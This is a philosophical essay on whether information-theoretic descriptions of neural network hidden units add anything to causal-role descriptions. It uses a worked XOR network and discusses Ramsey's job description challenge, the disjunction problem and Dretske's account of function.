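# Do information-theoretic accounts of neural network representations add anything to causal-role accounts?

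## What do an information description and a causal-role description say about a hidden unit?

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple elements called units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which sets the strength of that connection, then adds the results and computes a single number from the sum, called its activation. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a network of any useful size, a training procedure sets the weights. No engineer decides what a particular hidden unit will respond to, so researchers have to investigate this after training.

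Researchers who study neural networks often report that a hidden unit represents something, such as a vertical edge, a dog's head, or a positive tone in a sentence. They usually cite evidence that the unit carries information about the thing, meaning that the thing is more or less likely to be present given the unit's activation. Critics answer that a list of the unit's causes and effects describes it completely, and that "information" only renames part of the list. The philosopher William Ramsey, the best-known of these critics, challenges theorists to show how such a state serves as a representation at all.

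The dispute bears on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) define representations as internal components "whose function is to encode information" about things outside the system, and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. They grant that machine-learning researchers also use the word loosely for any intermediate pattern of activations, but suspect that even those who do so implicitly have the functional sense in mind.

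Their definition claims that a component carries information and that carrying it is the component's function. A measurement can settle the first claim. The second is harder to establish, and it matters in practice. One hope for the field is to detect deception by reading a model's internal states. An auditor doing this needs a unit's activation to covary with the deception, but covariation doesn't guarantee that the activation has the effects an engineer would need to stop the deception by changing the unit.

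### Vehicles and contents

Interpretability researchers mostly talk about "features" rather than representations, and they use the word both for something inside the network and for a property of the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that weights connect features, which makes features part of the network, but also that neurons recognise dog-related features, which makes them part of the image. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly mean properties of the input, but they also call features directions in a network's activation space.

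Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the part of the network that represents something, from the *content*, what it represents. We ask about content when we ask whether an image classifier represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things, and about vehicles when we ask which layer holds the curve detectors.

A vehicle can involve more than one unit. Early work on image classifiers found units that each seemed to stand for one visual attribute, but Williams and colleagues note that many researchers now think larger models spread each feature over many units. On that view, the vehicle is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for every unit. A direction specifies a weighted sum of the units' activations, in which some weights can be negative.

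### Counting bits in a small network

Claude Shannon's information theory supplies the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Let $X$ be some condition, such as whether an input is on, and let $U$ be a unit's activation. The entropy $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ gives the uncertainty about $X$ in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns the activation:

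$$I(X;U) = H(X) - H(X\mid U) = \sum_{x,u} p(x,u)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,u)}{p(x)\,p(u)}$$

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it never exceeds $H(X)$. It is also symmetric, so the activation carries as much information about the condition as the condition carries about the activation.

A small example network has two inputs, each on or off with equal probability and independently of the other. Every other unit comes on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. Hidden unit h1 gives both inputs a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on if at least one input is on. Hidden unit h2 has the same weights but a threshold of 1.5, so it needs both. The output unit gives h1 a weight of +1 and h2 a weight of −1, with a threshold of 0.5. It therefore comes on when h1 is on and h2 is off, which happens when exactly one input is on, so the network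 computes exclusive or.

The network needs hidden units because a single threshold unit could not do the task directly from the inputs. That unit has to stay off when no input is on, so its threshold cannot be negative. If each input alone can push it over that threshold, both together will too.

A third hidden unit, h3, copies the first input. Its weight to the output is zero.

| First input | Second input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
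| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | off | off | on |
| on | off | on | off | on | on |
| on | on | on | on | on | off |

h1 carries 0.311 bits of information about the first input. Without knowing h1, the uncertainty about that input is one bit. In three of the four cases h1 is on, and the first input is on in two of those three, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.918 bits. In the remaining case h1 is off, which means the first input is off too, so no uncertainty is left. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and subtracting this from the original one bit gives 0.311.

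The unit h1 carries 0.811 bits about the condition "at least one input is on". The condition holds three times in four, which makes it more predictable than a fair coin toss, so its entropy is 0.811 bits rather than 1. Since h1 carries all 0.811 bits, it tracks the condition perfectly. The other figures come from the same calculation.

| Unit | Bits about "the first input is on" | Bits about "at least one input is on" | Bits about "exactly one input is on" |
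| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| h2 | 0.311 | 0.123 | 0.311 |
| h1 and h2 together | 0.5 | 0.811 | 1 |
| h3 | 1 | 0.311 | 0 |

The row for the pair shows why a vehicle may be larger than a unit. Units h1 and h2 each carry at most 0.311 bits about whether exactly one input is on, but together they carry the full bit, more than the sum of their separate shares. The direction that picks out this property is h1's activation minus h2's, which, counting on as 1 and off as 0, equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

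Under the loosest standard in use, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whatever effects the state has. By this standard, every cell above zero in the table indicates a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call the standard Level 1 in *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They say this usage is common in machine learning, where people routinely describe a hidden layer's activity as a representation of the input. They defend it for some purposes because it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of activations without first settling what a representation is.

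### The same units by cause and effect

A causal-role description needs no probabilities. Either input turns h1 on, and h1 pushes the output on. Both inputs together turn h2 on, and h2 cancels the push from h1.

The description also covers what would happen if an experimenter set an activation by hand. Forcing h1 off keeps the output off for every input. Forcing h1 on changes the output only when both inputs are off, in which case the output comes on. Forcing h2 off makes the output come on when both inputs are on, so the network computes "at least one" instead of "exactly one".

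Doing the same to h3 changes nothing, because h3 has a cause, the first input, but no effect inside the network. Yet if we ranked the hidden units by their information about the first input, h3 would come first, with a perfect score, above the two units that affect the output. A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, would easily find that information.

Baker and colleagues separate four things that people conflate: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's task, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it. h3 meets the first three conditions. It carries information about the first input, which any network needs to compute exclusive or, and it does so in a very simple format. But the network doesn't use that information, so h3 falls short of what Baker and colleagues call Level 3, where a representation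 has to play a causal role downstream. They cite experimental evidence that real systems also contain decodable information with no causal effect.

Units that the network uses can also carry information that it doesn't use. The sum of the activations of h1 and h2 gives the number of inputs that are on (0, 1 or 2), so this direction carries more information than the difference does. But raising both activations by the same amount doesn't change the output, because the output unit responds only to the difference.

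The mismatch runs the other way as well. With fair and independent inputs, the first input carries zero bits about the output: whether it is on or off, the output is on half the time. Flip the first input while holding the second fixed, though, and the output flips every time. Here a cause that never fails to make a difference has a mutual information of zero with its effect. (The two inputs *jointly* carry the full bit, so a more careful information-theoretic analysis would find the dependence. A table of single-variable bit counts doesn't.)

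The two descriptions don't conflict. Anyone who knows what activates a unit and how often each input occurs can calculate the unit's bit counts, which is how the figures above were obtained. But the bit counts aren't enough to work out what activates the unit. If h1 were replaced with a unit that is on exactly when h1 would have been off, the new unit would carry the same 0.811 bits about whether at least one input is on. However, with the same outgoing weights, the network would give the wrong output for three of the four inputs. The critics' case starts from this asymmetry, which makes the bit counts look like a lossy summary of causal facts.

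The critics face one complication. If the second input is always off, the weights and the effects of setting any activation stay the same, but h1 carries a full bit about the first input instead of 0.311. Bit counts depend on how often things happen, which a description of the network's causal workings leaves out. This may not matter much, because a critic can add the frequencies to the facts about the world without mentioning information.

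### Narrow and wide causal roles

So far the causal description has stopped at the network's own inputs and outputs, but it could go further. If the inputs come from two door sensors and the output drives a warning lamp, an open door is among the causes of h1's activation and a lit lamp is among its effects. In another building, the same network might be wired to smoke detectors. A *narrow* causal-role description of h1, which stops at the network's inputs and outputs, is the same in both buildings, but a *wide* one differs because it also includes causes and effects in the world.

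The distinction comes from the philosophy of language and mind. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, discusses the view that a thought or word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, perception and decision. He distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stay inside the body, from "long-arm" roles, which also involve things in the outside world. A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam motivated the long-arm version. It describes a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. People there have inner states with the same short-arm roles as ours, yet when they think "water is greenish" they are arguably thinking about something else. Some philosophers responded by splitting meaning into an internal factor and a referential one, while Gilbert Harman preferred a single role that extends into the world.

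An information description of a hidden unit has to add something to the unit's wide causal role. The information that h1 carries about a door is a relation between the unit and the world, so a narrow description necessarily omits it. But a wide causal role also includes the door, so showing only that information adds what the narrow description omits would do little to defend the information-theoretic account.

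Anyone giving a causal-role description, narrow or wide, must also choose which causes and effects count. Computing h1's activation warms the chip slightly, but no one thinks this tells us what h1 represents. Block (1986) calls conceptual role "total causal role, abstractly described", and compares it with the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dinners but excludes any amusement they give to penguins. A defender of the information account could argue that the choice of causes and effects may already rely on an idea of what the unit is for.

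### Two notions of function

What a unit is for is a matter of its function, and philosophers of biology use that word in two main senses.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties functions to the explanation of capacities. An assembly line can build a product because the worker at each station can do a simpler task and the tasks are done in the right order. A worker's function is the task that this explanation cites. More generally, a part has the *contribution function* of doing something, relative to an analysis of what the whole system can do, if the part can do it and the analysis succeeds partly by citing that ability. Relative to an analysis of how the network computes exclusive or, h1 has the contribution function of coming on when at least one input is on, and h3 has no contribution function.

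Contribution functions depend on what someone wants to explain. The heart pumps blood, but Weber (2026) points out in *Causal Role Theories* that an investigation of the sounds of circulation would give it the function of thumping. By the same reasoning, h3 has a contribution function in an account of why the chip draws as much power as it does. Cummins replies that some of these analyses are better than others. An analysis is valuable to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's ability and different in kind from it, and that the organisation of the parts helps explain the system's ability. Analysing circulatory noise into the noises of organs does poorly by these criteria. The analysis of the exclusive-or network does somewhat better, because h1 and h2 can compute exclusive or when arranged as they are in the network, though neither can do so alone.

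A *selected function* depends on history instead. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think deter biting flies. If stripes spread because they deterred flies, then that is their function, and entertaining tourists is a side effect. Garson thinks some processes other than natural selection also create new functions. Trial-and-error learning does so by keeping some behaviours over others because of their rewards, and the brain does so by keeping some synapses over others, although synapses do not reproduce. His theory concerns living things, but a broader sense of selected function includes design, where an engineer keeps a part for what it does, and may include gradient descent, the procedure that trains most networks by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce error.

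Contribution function and selected function differ most clearly when something breaks. Suppose a fault leaves h1 permanently on, so that the output comes on even with both inputs off. h1 now carries no information about anything, and in causal terms, the inputs no longer affect it. Neither description implies that something has gone wrong. Contribution function doesn't help much either, because a part that has lost an ability has also lost any function that consisted in using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in its 2026 revision, gives the parallel case of a heart with a hole in its septum. On Cummins's account, a heart that can't circulate enough blood to sustain life lacks that function rather than malfunctioning, and Cummins accepts this result. On a selected-function account, h1 still has the function it was put there to perform,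 but fails to perform it.

History can also give h3 a function that isn't apparent from its current wiring. If an engineer installed h3 to report the first input to a second output and later removed that output, h3 would still have the selected function of reporting the first input, even though it contributes nothing to any current output. Many philosophers accept both selected functions, which explain why a part is present, and causal-role functions, which explain how the whole works, so there is generally no need to choose between them. But when someone says that a unit's function is to carry information, it matters which kind of function they mean.

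### What remains in dispute

Some recent definitions of representation in networks require both information and a causal role. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that activations correlate with a property, that the model use this information to perform its task, and that the activations be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar list that Harding proposed in 2023. It keeps similar conditions on information and use but argues that misrepresentation should not be a criterion. Unit h3 fails both sets of criteria, which is the correct result.

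A critic will object to the condition on use. It requires the network to use the information in h1, but we can observe only that h1's activation affects the output. If using the information just means that the activation has those effects, the condition is a causal one described in informational terms. If it means something more, defenders of the condition have to say what. The obvious candidate is function, meaning that the activation has its effects, and the unit exists or keeps its weights, because of what the activation covaries with.

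We can ask whether hidden units ever have the function of carrying information, or only the function of passing causes along. We can also ask whether saying that they carry information as a function explains anything that the wide causal facts do not. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second. For example, h1 might have the function of carrying information about whether any input is on, even if every fact about when the output comes on follows from the inputs and the network's three thresholds and six working weights.

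## Why is covarying with an input not enough to represent it?

Unit h3 covaries perfectly with the first input, but the network doesn't use the unit, so many people would refuse to call it a representation. Ramsey's objection also applies to units like h1 and h2, which the network depends on. Nearly every working part of a machine responds reliably to something and then affects something else, and he doesn't see why doing this inside a neural network should count as representing.

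### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking, as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, how the internal nodes of the new neural network models functioned as representations. He often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing". He concludes that representations have a real explanatory role in classical theories, which treat the mind as a computer manipulating symbols. In most neural network models and much of neuroscience, he thinks the states called representations serve some other function.

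Ramsey calls his test the *job description challenge* and sets it out in the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*. Anyone who claims that a physical state is a representation has to explain what the state does in its system that amounts to representing. Ramsey imagines a biologist who claims to have found a pump. When asked how it pumps, she says only that it absorbs a chemical compound. That describes a sponge, because a pump has to move material from one place to another.

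A theorist can fail the challenge by leaving the important part unexplained. Maps, road signs and thermometers represent things because people read them, but putting a reader inside the head doesn't explain a mind, since the reader's mind would need explaining too. The opposite failure is to define representing so broadly that nearly everything does it. Ramsey's example is a definition by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence: X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. By this definition, a beer Ramsey drinks designates the other food he has eaten, because his digestive system takes in the beer and what it does next depends on that food.

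The challenge concerns how a state serves as a representation, not what it represents. The position of a compass needle depends by physical law on the direction of magnetic north, which explains why it indicates north and not the nearest town. But the needle serves as a representation because people use it to find their way. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone navigates by it. Similarly, the bit counts for h1 help us work out what h1 would represent if it represented anything, but not whether it does.

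A researcher might answer that "representation" is a technical term, which can mean whatever is useful. Ramsey accepts technical senses only if they overlap with the ordinary one, because theorists rely on what the ordinary one implies. In particular, they expect to be able to explain mistakes by saying, for example, that an animal did the wrong thing because it represented the world wrongly. A state that can't misrepresent anything can't explain mistakes this way. Ramsey admits that deciding whether a role is recognisably representational takes judgement, since he thinks the ordinary concept is a loose cluster of features with no definition. That makes his test less decisive than the comparison with pumps suggests, because everyone agrees on what pumps do.

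### Receptors, firing pins and rust

Ramsey uses the term *receptor* for a state that theorists call a representation only because it responds reliably to some condition. In his chapter *The receptor notion and its problems*, he notes that neuroscientists often call such states detectors. *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, formulates the receptor notion as the claim that a state represents a condition if the condition regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey's examples include cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap.

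He also discusses the hidden units of NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in the 1980s to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time, and its output units specified the sound of the middle one. It learned from examples, without being given rules of pronunciation. Researchers who examined the trained network found that vowels and consonants produced separate groups of activation patterns in the hidden layer.

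The evidence for saying that the hidden layer came to represent the difference between vowels and consonants is that certain letters reliably cause certain patterns, which then affect the output. Ramsey thinks states with this role are better described as "relay circuits or causal mediators".

If reliable causation were enough to make NETtalk's hidden units representations, many other things would be representations too. *Representation Re-construed* reports Ramsey's two best-known counterexamples. Pulling a gun's trigger reliably drives the firing pin forward, so the pin would represent the state of the trigger. Water and oxygen reliably make iron rust, so rust would represent water and oxygen. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, mentions a third, a spark plug that would represent the accelerator pedal. Ramsey considers these results absurd and concludes that responding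 reliably to something is not a representational role.

Rust is a weaker counterexample to the receptor notion than the firing pin is. Like h3, rust has a reliable cause but plays no part in producing any system's behaviour, so a definition that requires such a part excludes both. (A conservator can learn from rust that a statue got wet, but then the conservator is using the rust, as a walker uses a compass.) The firing pin is harder to exclude because, like h1, it responds to a cause and produces an effect, and the machine doesn't work without it.

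*Representation Re-construed* points out that cognitive scientists don't believe that firing pins represent anything, so a fair account of how they use the word "represent" shouldn't imply that firing pins do. The paper adds the condition that the state must belong to a mechanism that produces behaviour in something we see as an organism, meaning something to which we attribute goals and behaviour that serves them. We rarely see guns this way. Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. People are about as willing to say that Herbert's sensors represent cans as they are to say that Herbert has goals.

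This seems right about how people talk, but it helps less with h1, because whether h1 counts as a representation would depend on the attitude of whoever was looking at the network. The paper concedes that its account describes the person who ascribes a representation more than the system that has it.

Sprevak has a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, and I think its logic is right. Ramsey himself separates what a state means from how it serves as a representation, so reliable causation could settle the meaning even if something else makes the state a representation. For example, an edge detector in the visual cortex contributes to a wider model of the scene, and we explain the animal's success partly by saying that the cell's activity stands in for a real edge.

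The firing pin example shows that covarying with something isn't sufficient for representing it. Some states may represent what they covary with, so anyone who applies the argument to NETtalk still has to check what else its hidden units do.

### Horse, or cow at night

Even if a unit represents something, covariation has trouble settling what it represents. Suppose a network sorts photographs by animal, and one of its hidden units activates for every horse. The unit also activates for cows at night, when little more than a dark four-legged outline is visible. We would like to say that the unit represents horses and misrepresents cows at night as horses. But its activation covaries even better with "horse or cow at night". If that is the unit's content, its response to the cow is correct, and it can never misrepresent anything. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and Jerry Fodor's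 work in the 1980s made it a standard test for theories of content.

Counting bits doesn't help. Take 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses and 20 show cows at night, and let the unit come on for exactly those 120. Write $H(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no condition with probability $p$. The unit's information about whether the photograph shows a horse is

$$H(0.1) - 0.12 \times H(100/120) = 0.469 - 0.078 = 0.391 \text{ bits}$$

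The unit carries $H(0.12)$, or 0.529 bits, of information about whether the photograph shows either a horse or a cow at night. Even with different probabilities, it would carry at least as much information about this disjunction as about any other condition. A unit can't carry more information about a condition than its own entropy, and if the input fixes whether the unit is on, it always reaches that limit for the condition "one of the things that turn this unit on". So if we gave each unit the content about which it carries the most information, no other content could ever beat one that makes error impossible.

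This matters to an engineer trying to fix the classifier. If the unit represents horses, it misrepresented the cow, and the layers that feed it need fixing. If it represents horses or cows at night, it represented the cow correctly, and the error arose in the later layers. The activations are the same in both cases, and an account based on covariation alone would always place the error in the later layers.

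Animals raise the same problem. A frog's fly-detecting cells also respond to small metal pellets, so by covariation alone they represent flies-or-pellets. Baker and colleagues describe a different failure, which doesn't involve a disjunction. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. But its activity depends on their positions as closely as before, so it carries just as much information about them. Similarly, the inverted version of h1 kept all its bits although the network's output went wrong.

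They also point out that a visual cortex cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, with a boundary between two objects, and with a small element of texture. The classifier's unit likewise covaries with horses, with horse-shaped outlines, and with photographs that people would label "horse". Covariation alone gives no reason to say that the cell or the unit represents one of these rather than another.

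Fodor's own solution would be that cows at night turn the unit on only because horses do, whereas horses would turn it on even if cows didn't. Further training could test part of this. Adding correctly labelled cows at night to the training data might remove the response to cows and leave the response to horses. But training that removed the response to horses in daylight might leave the response to dark outlines intact, and then the link to cows wouldn't depend on the link to horses in the way Fodor needs.

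### Dretske's three conditions

Fred Dretske's remedy keeps covariation but adds to it. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, sets out the account he gave in 1988 as three conditions for an internal state to represent things of some kind:

1. **Covariation.** The state is present when things of that kind are present, and absent when they are absent.
2. **A lawful causal link.** The covariation holds because those things cause the state, or are a necessary part of its cause, as a matter of law.
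3. **Function.** The state's role in the system is to carry information about whether those things are present.

The causal condition excludes coincidences. If every horse in a small set of test photographs faced left, and no other animal did, a unit that responds to left-facing animals would covary with horses even though being a horse isn't what activates it. The function condition excludes the most cases, because many states satisfy the other two conditions without representing anything. Salay's example is lightning, which can't occur without a large electrical field but doesn't represent one.

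Dretske has to explain where this function comes from without bringing back a reader who uses the state to find things out. He appeals to natural selection and learning. In an example that Salay quotes, an animal called Buster can see nearby Os, which are dangerous to animals like him. An internal state occurs in Buster when an O is present. As he learns to avoid Os, his internal circuitry changes so that this state starts to cause him to move away from them.

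Buster moved just now because an O appeared and produced the internal state, which set off the movement. Dretske calls a cause of this sort a *triggering cause*. A different cause explains why the state sets off that movement, rather than another movement or none. Earlier learning connected the state to avoidance because the state occurred when Os were around. Had it occurred at random, connecting it to avoidance would not have helped Buster. Whatever explains why the connection exists is a *structuring cause*.

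For Dretske, information matters as a structuring cause. It has no additional effect at the moment of flight, since an experimenter who produced the state with an electrode would get the same movement with no O present. But the fact that the state carried information about Os helps to explain why Buster now has a mechanism that turns this state into flight. Dretske therefore has a direct answer to the job description challenge. Ramsey even quotes him for the requirement that the content of representations "must be relevant to the kind of effects they produce".

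Dretske also needs function to make error possible. Suppose a harmless lookalike of an O sets off Buster's internal state. The state covaries with Os-or-lookalikes, but learning connected it to avoidance because of its link with Os, and lookalikes played no part in that history. Its function is therefore to indicate Os, and it fails to perform that function when a lookalike sets it off. The classifier's unit could be wrong about cows at night in the same way if training can give a unit such a function, which is disputed.

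Appealing to history settles what a state represents only as far as that history distinguishes between the candidates. One of Dretske's examples concerns bacteria that thrive only without oxygen. They contain iron deposits called magnetosomes, which line up with magnetic north, and in their habitat this is also the direction of deeper, oxygen-free water. Dretske holds that the magnetosomes represent the direction of oxygen-free water. Suppose someone holds a magnet nearby and a bacterium swims up towards the surface. The magnetosomes may have misrepresented where the safe water is, or they may have correctly indicated the local magnetic field, which happened not to lead to safe water. Selection favoured the magnetosomes while the two directions coincided, so it is hard to see how the history alone could determine which one they represent. The causal condition arguably favours the magnetic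 field, since that is what turns the magnetosomes.

### Looser and stricter definitions

Researchers who work at Level 1, where any state that carries information counts as a representation, aren't necessarily confused. Baker and colleagues note that your heart rate then represents how excited you are. But some representations can still be better than others. One standard is that an internal state should contain all the task-relevant information in the input and nothing else.

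Units h1 and h2 together do not meet this standard. They distinguish between zero, one and two inputs being on, which gives 1.5 bits about the inputs, but the task needs only one bit. The difference between their activations does meet the standard. These claims are true and useful whether or not h1 "really" represents anything. Calling a state a representation in this sense causes problems only if someone then assumes that the state can misrepresent something or that it has one definite content.

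At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that some later stage could use, or both. A rat looking for food in a maze has little use for the texture of the walls unless it needs to climb them. Signals from the retina contain plenty of useful information about what an object is, but in a format that needs a lot of further processing.

Assigning a task to a brain area makes it possible for the area to misrepresent. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets, and Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that a face-selective area of the brain responds to both in the same way. At Level 1, the area represents faces-or-outlets. If its task is to identify other humans, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. They add that the responses to faces and outlets might differ, but that a simple decoder might be unable to tell them apart,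 and its mistakes could then count as misrepresentations too.

By the same reasoning, the classifier's unit misrepresents cows at night if its task is to help name the animal. No history is needed, but someone has to specify the task. If the same network's task were to warn drivers about large animals on the road, "horse or cow at night" would be a suitable content for the unit, and there would be no mistake to explain. Level 3 adds the requirement that the system use the state. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels by correctness, since they think different research projects need different concepts.

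Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, are less permissive. They think that neuroscientists should require four things before they say that some neural activity represents a feature of the world:

- **Correspondence.** The activity correlates with the feature. This can't be enough, they argue, because many animals flee from any dark shape that looms towards them. The activity that makes them flee may correlate best with looming, but looming patterns of light aren't dangerous, and researchers usually assume that the animal represents something that is.
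- **Causing behaviour.** The correspondence has to play a causal part in behaviour related to the feature. Testing this in a brain means changing the right neurons and no others, which is still difficult in many animals.
- **Exclusivity.** The activity has to make its contribution alone, so that blocking it blocks the behaviour.
- **Teleology.** The activity must have a purpose that determines when it is misrepresenting. The purpose may come from the activity's history of selection, or from its contribution to a goal that the system would adjust its behaviour to reach.

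Exclusivity is the most unusual of these, and a small change to the exclusive-or network illustrates it. If we add a duplicate of h1, with the same weight of +1 to the output, and change h2's weight from −1 to −2, the network still computes exclusive or, even when one copy of h1 stops working. Neither copy passes the exclusivity test, although each has the same causes as the original h1 and affects the output just as strongly. Baker, Lansdell and Kording would say that the representation, if there is one, includes both copies.

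The definitions give different verdicts on the original three hidden units:

| Definition | h1 | h2 | h3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receptor notion, or Level 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Level 2, if the task is exclusive or | yes | yes | yes |
| Level 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Dretske's three conditions | depends on its history | depends on its history | depends on its history |
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording's four criteria | yes, if it has a purpose | yes, if it has a purpose | no |

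Unit h3's "yes" at Level 2 depends on the task. If the task were to report the second input, its information would be useless.

On Dretske's account, whether h1 represents anything depends on why the network is wired as it is, which the wiring alone doesn't show. If an engineer connected h1 to the output because it comes on when at least one input is on, then h1 plausibly has the function of carrying that information. If the weights came from a random draw that happened to work, none of the units has any such function, even though the network behaves identically. Baker, Lansdell and Kording's notion of teleology raises the same question about h1 and h2 if purposes come from history. If purposes come from goals, the network on its own probably has no purposes, because it does nothing to compensate when a unit fails.

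Baker, Lansdell and Kording recognise that a state could correlate with a feature and affect behaviour while being a mere causal relay, and they hope that exclusivity will help to rule out such cases. A gun's firing pin suggests that it won't rule out all of them. The pin's movement corresponds to the trigger's and causes the shot, and the gun won't fire without it. The pin also has a purpose that it can fail to serve, since a pin that moves forward when nobody has pulled the trigger is defective. One could reply that guns don't behave, or that the pin's purpose is to strike the cartridge and not to correspond with anything. The second reply is more promising, but Ramsey can say the same about a hidden unit, and he argues that the firing pin meets even Dretske's conditions.

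## Do hidden units have the wrong function to be representations?

Dretske's account gives hidden units their best chance of passing Ramsey's test. Ramsey replies that hidden units may well have functions, but that carrying information isn't one of them. In 1997 he had already argued that connectionist theories, which use neural networks to explain mental abilities, would lose nothing if people stopped regarding hidden units and weights as internal representations. He turned to Dretske's account in a 2003 article and again in his book, where he complains that the receptor notion has left people with deep misconceptions about the newer theories of the mind.

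### The argument in steps

For convenience, call his objection the *wrong-function argument*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state represents a condition only if it functions as a representation. A state that responds to the condition must therefore have the job of informing the rest of the system about it.
2. A part's job is whatever selection, learning or a designer put it there to do.
3. These processes put parts like hidden units in place because the parts respond reliably to some condition and cause a suitable effect.
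4. Putting a part in place because it responds reliably is not the same as putting it there to inform anything.
5. Unless there is some further reason to think that the part informs, its job is just to pass causes along.
6. So responding reliably to a condition, even with a history of selection behind it, doesn't make a part a representation.

Dretske could accept everything up to step 3 (leaving aside whether training a network is the right kind of process), so the dispute is about step 4.

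In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) reports an example that Ramsey uses to support this step. A gardener plants a tree so that its shadow will fall on a certain spot at a certain time of day. The gardener relies on the shadow's position depending on the sun's, but only to get shade. Someone else might use the same tree as a sundial. The dependence is the same in both cases, but the tree represents something only when it is used as a sundial. In Ramsey's words, people can employ a structure "qua reliable respondent" without employing it "qua representation".

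*Representation Re-construed* traces the disagreement to the principle that if a mechanism contains a part because the part carries information, then the part's function is to carry information. Ramsey attributes this principle to Dretske and rejects it, but he can still grant that the information explains why the part is there. An actor may get a role because he is famous, but his job is to act, not to be famous. In 2003, though, Ramsey also doubted that information had anything to do with why selection kept the parts in Dretske's examples, which is a stronger claim and easier to refute.

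### Magnetosomes and salt

His main example is the magnetosomes that steer certain bacteria towards oxygen-free water. Dretske thinks natural selection connected the magnetosomes to the flagella, which propel the bacteria, because the magnetosomes indicate where that water is. In a passage that Salay quotes, Ramsey agrees that the connection exists because the magnetosomes respond reliably to oxygen-free conditions, but he wants a further reason to believe that it exists because of the resulting information. He points out that the flagella don't use the magnetosomes "to discover something about anaerobic conditions". He distinguishes between a causal mediator, which links a condition to a movement, and an informer, which gives information about the condition to one part of the system. He sees no evidence that the magnetosomes are informers.

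This reflects Ramsey's deflationary view of information. He thinks that phrases like "information flow" encourage people to treat information as stuff that moves through a system and makes things happen. On his view, one thing carries information about another only in the sense that someone could use the first to learn about the second. The two need not affect each other. If one plank is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then anyone who measures the first plank learns something about the length of the third, which could be in another country. There is an enormous amount of information in this sense, and nobody ever uses most of it.

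Salay endorses the argument and adds her own example. If she squirts a drop of water onto some salt, the salt starts to dissolve. An observer could infer from this that a liquid is present and, with the right equipment, work out when it arrived. But the salt dissolves whether or not anyone draws these conclusions.

The salt example shows that a process can carry information that plays no part in it, as hidden unit h3 showed inside a network. But it doesn't show that the information plays no part in the bacteria. Nothing selected the salt for dissolving, and the salt is no better or worse off if water is present when it dissolves, whereas a bacterium whose magnetosomes point the wrong way swims into water that harms it.

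### Is responding reliably different from carrying information?

The deflationary view is hard to reconcile with the claim that selection favoured magnetosomes for their reliable responses and not for their information. If carrying information about oxygen-free water is just standing in a reliable relation to it, then selecting for the relation is selecting for the information, because they are the same property.

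Ramsey could reply that information is what an observer could learn from the relation, rather than the relation itself. The two would then be different properties, and what an observer could learn plainly had no influence on the evolution of bacteria. But Dretske doesn't need it to have had any. As Ganson explains in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Dretske uses the familiar notion of information as changing probabilities, and magnetosomes changed probabilities long before anyone could learn from them.

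Saying that magnetosomes "respond" to oxygen-free conditions is also a problem, because the magnetic field turns them. Facing magnetic north helps a bacterium only because of where it lives.

Suppose someone moves a bacterium from the northern hemisphere to the southern, where the magnetic field slopes upwards instead of downwards. The magnetosomes still turn with the field and the flagella still push as before, but the bacterium now swims up towards the oxygen, so the mechanism no longer benefits it. The magnetosomes' response to the field and its effect on movement therefore can't fully explain why selection kept them. The explanation also has to mention the correlation between the direction in which they point and the direction of oxygen-free water.

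Ramsey is therefore right that what an observer could learn is irrelevant. But if "carrying information" means covarying with a condition, as it does when researchers measure it in bits, then selection did favour the magnetosomes for the information they carry. His 2003 claim only looks plausible because "responds reliably to anaerobic conditions" suggests a direct causal link that isn't there. (A critic can still say that the correlation belongs to the magnetosomes' wide causal role, since facts about the Earth's field explain it. That is an objection to the value of talking about information, and not to the claim that selection was sensitive to it.)

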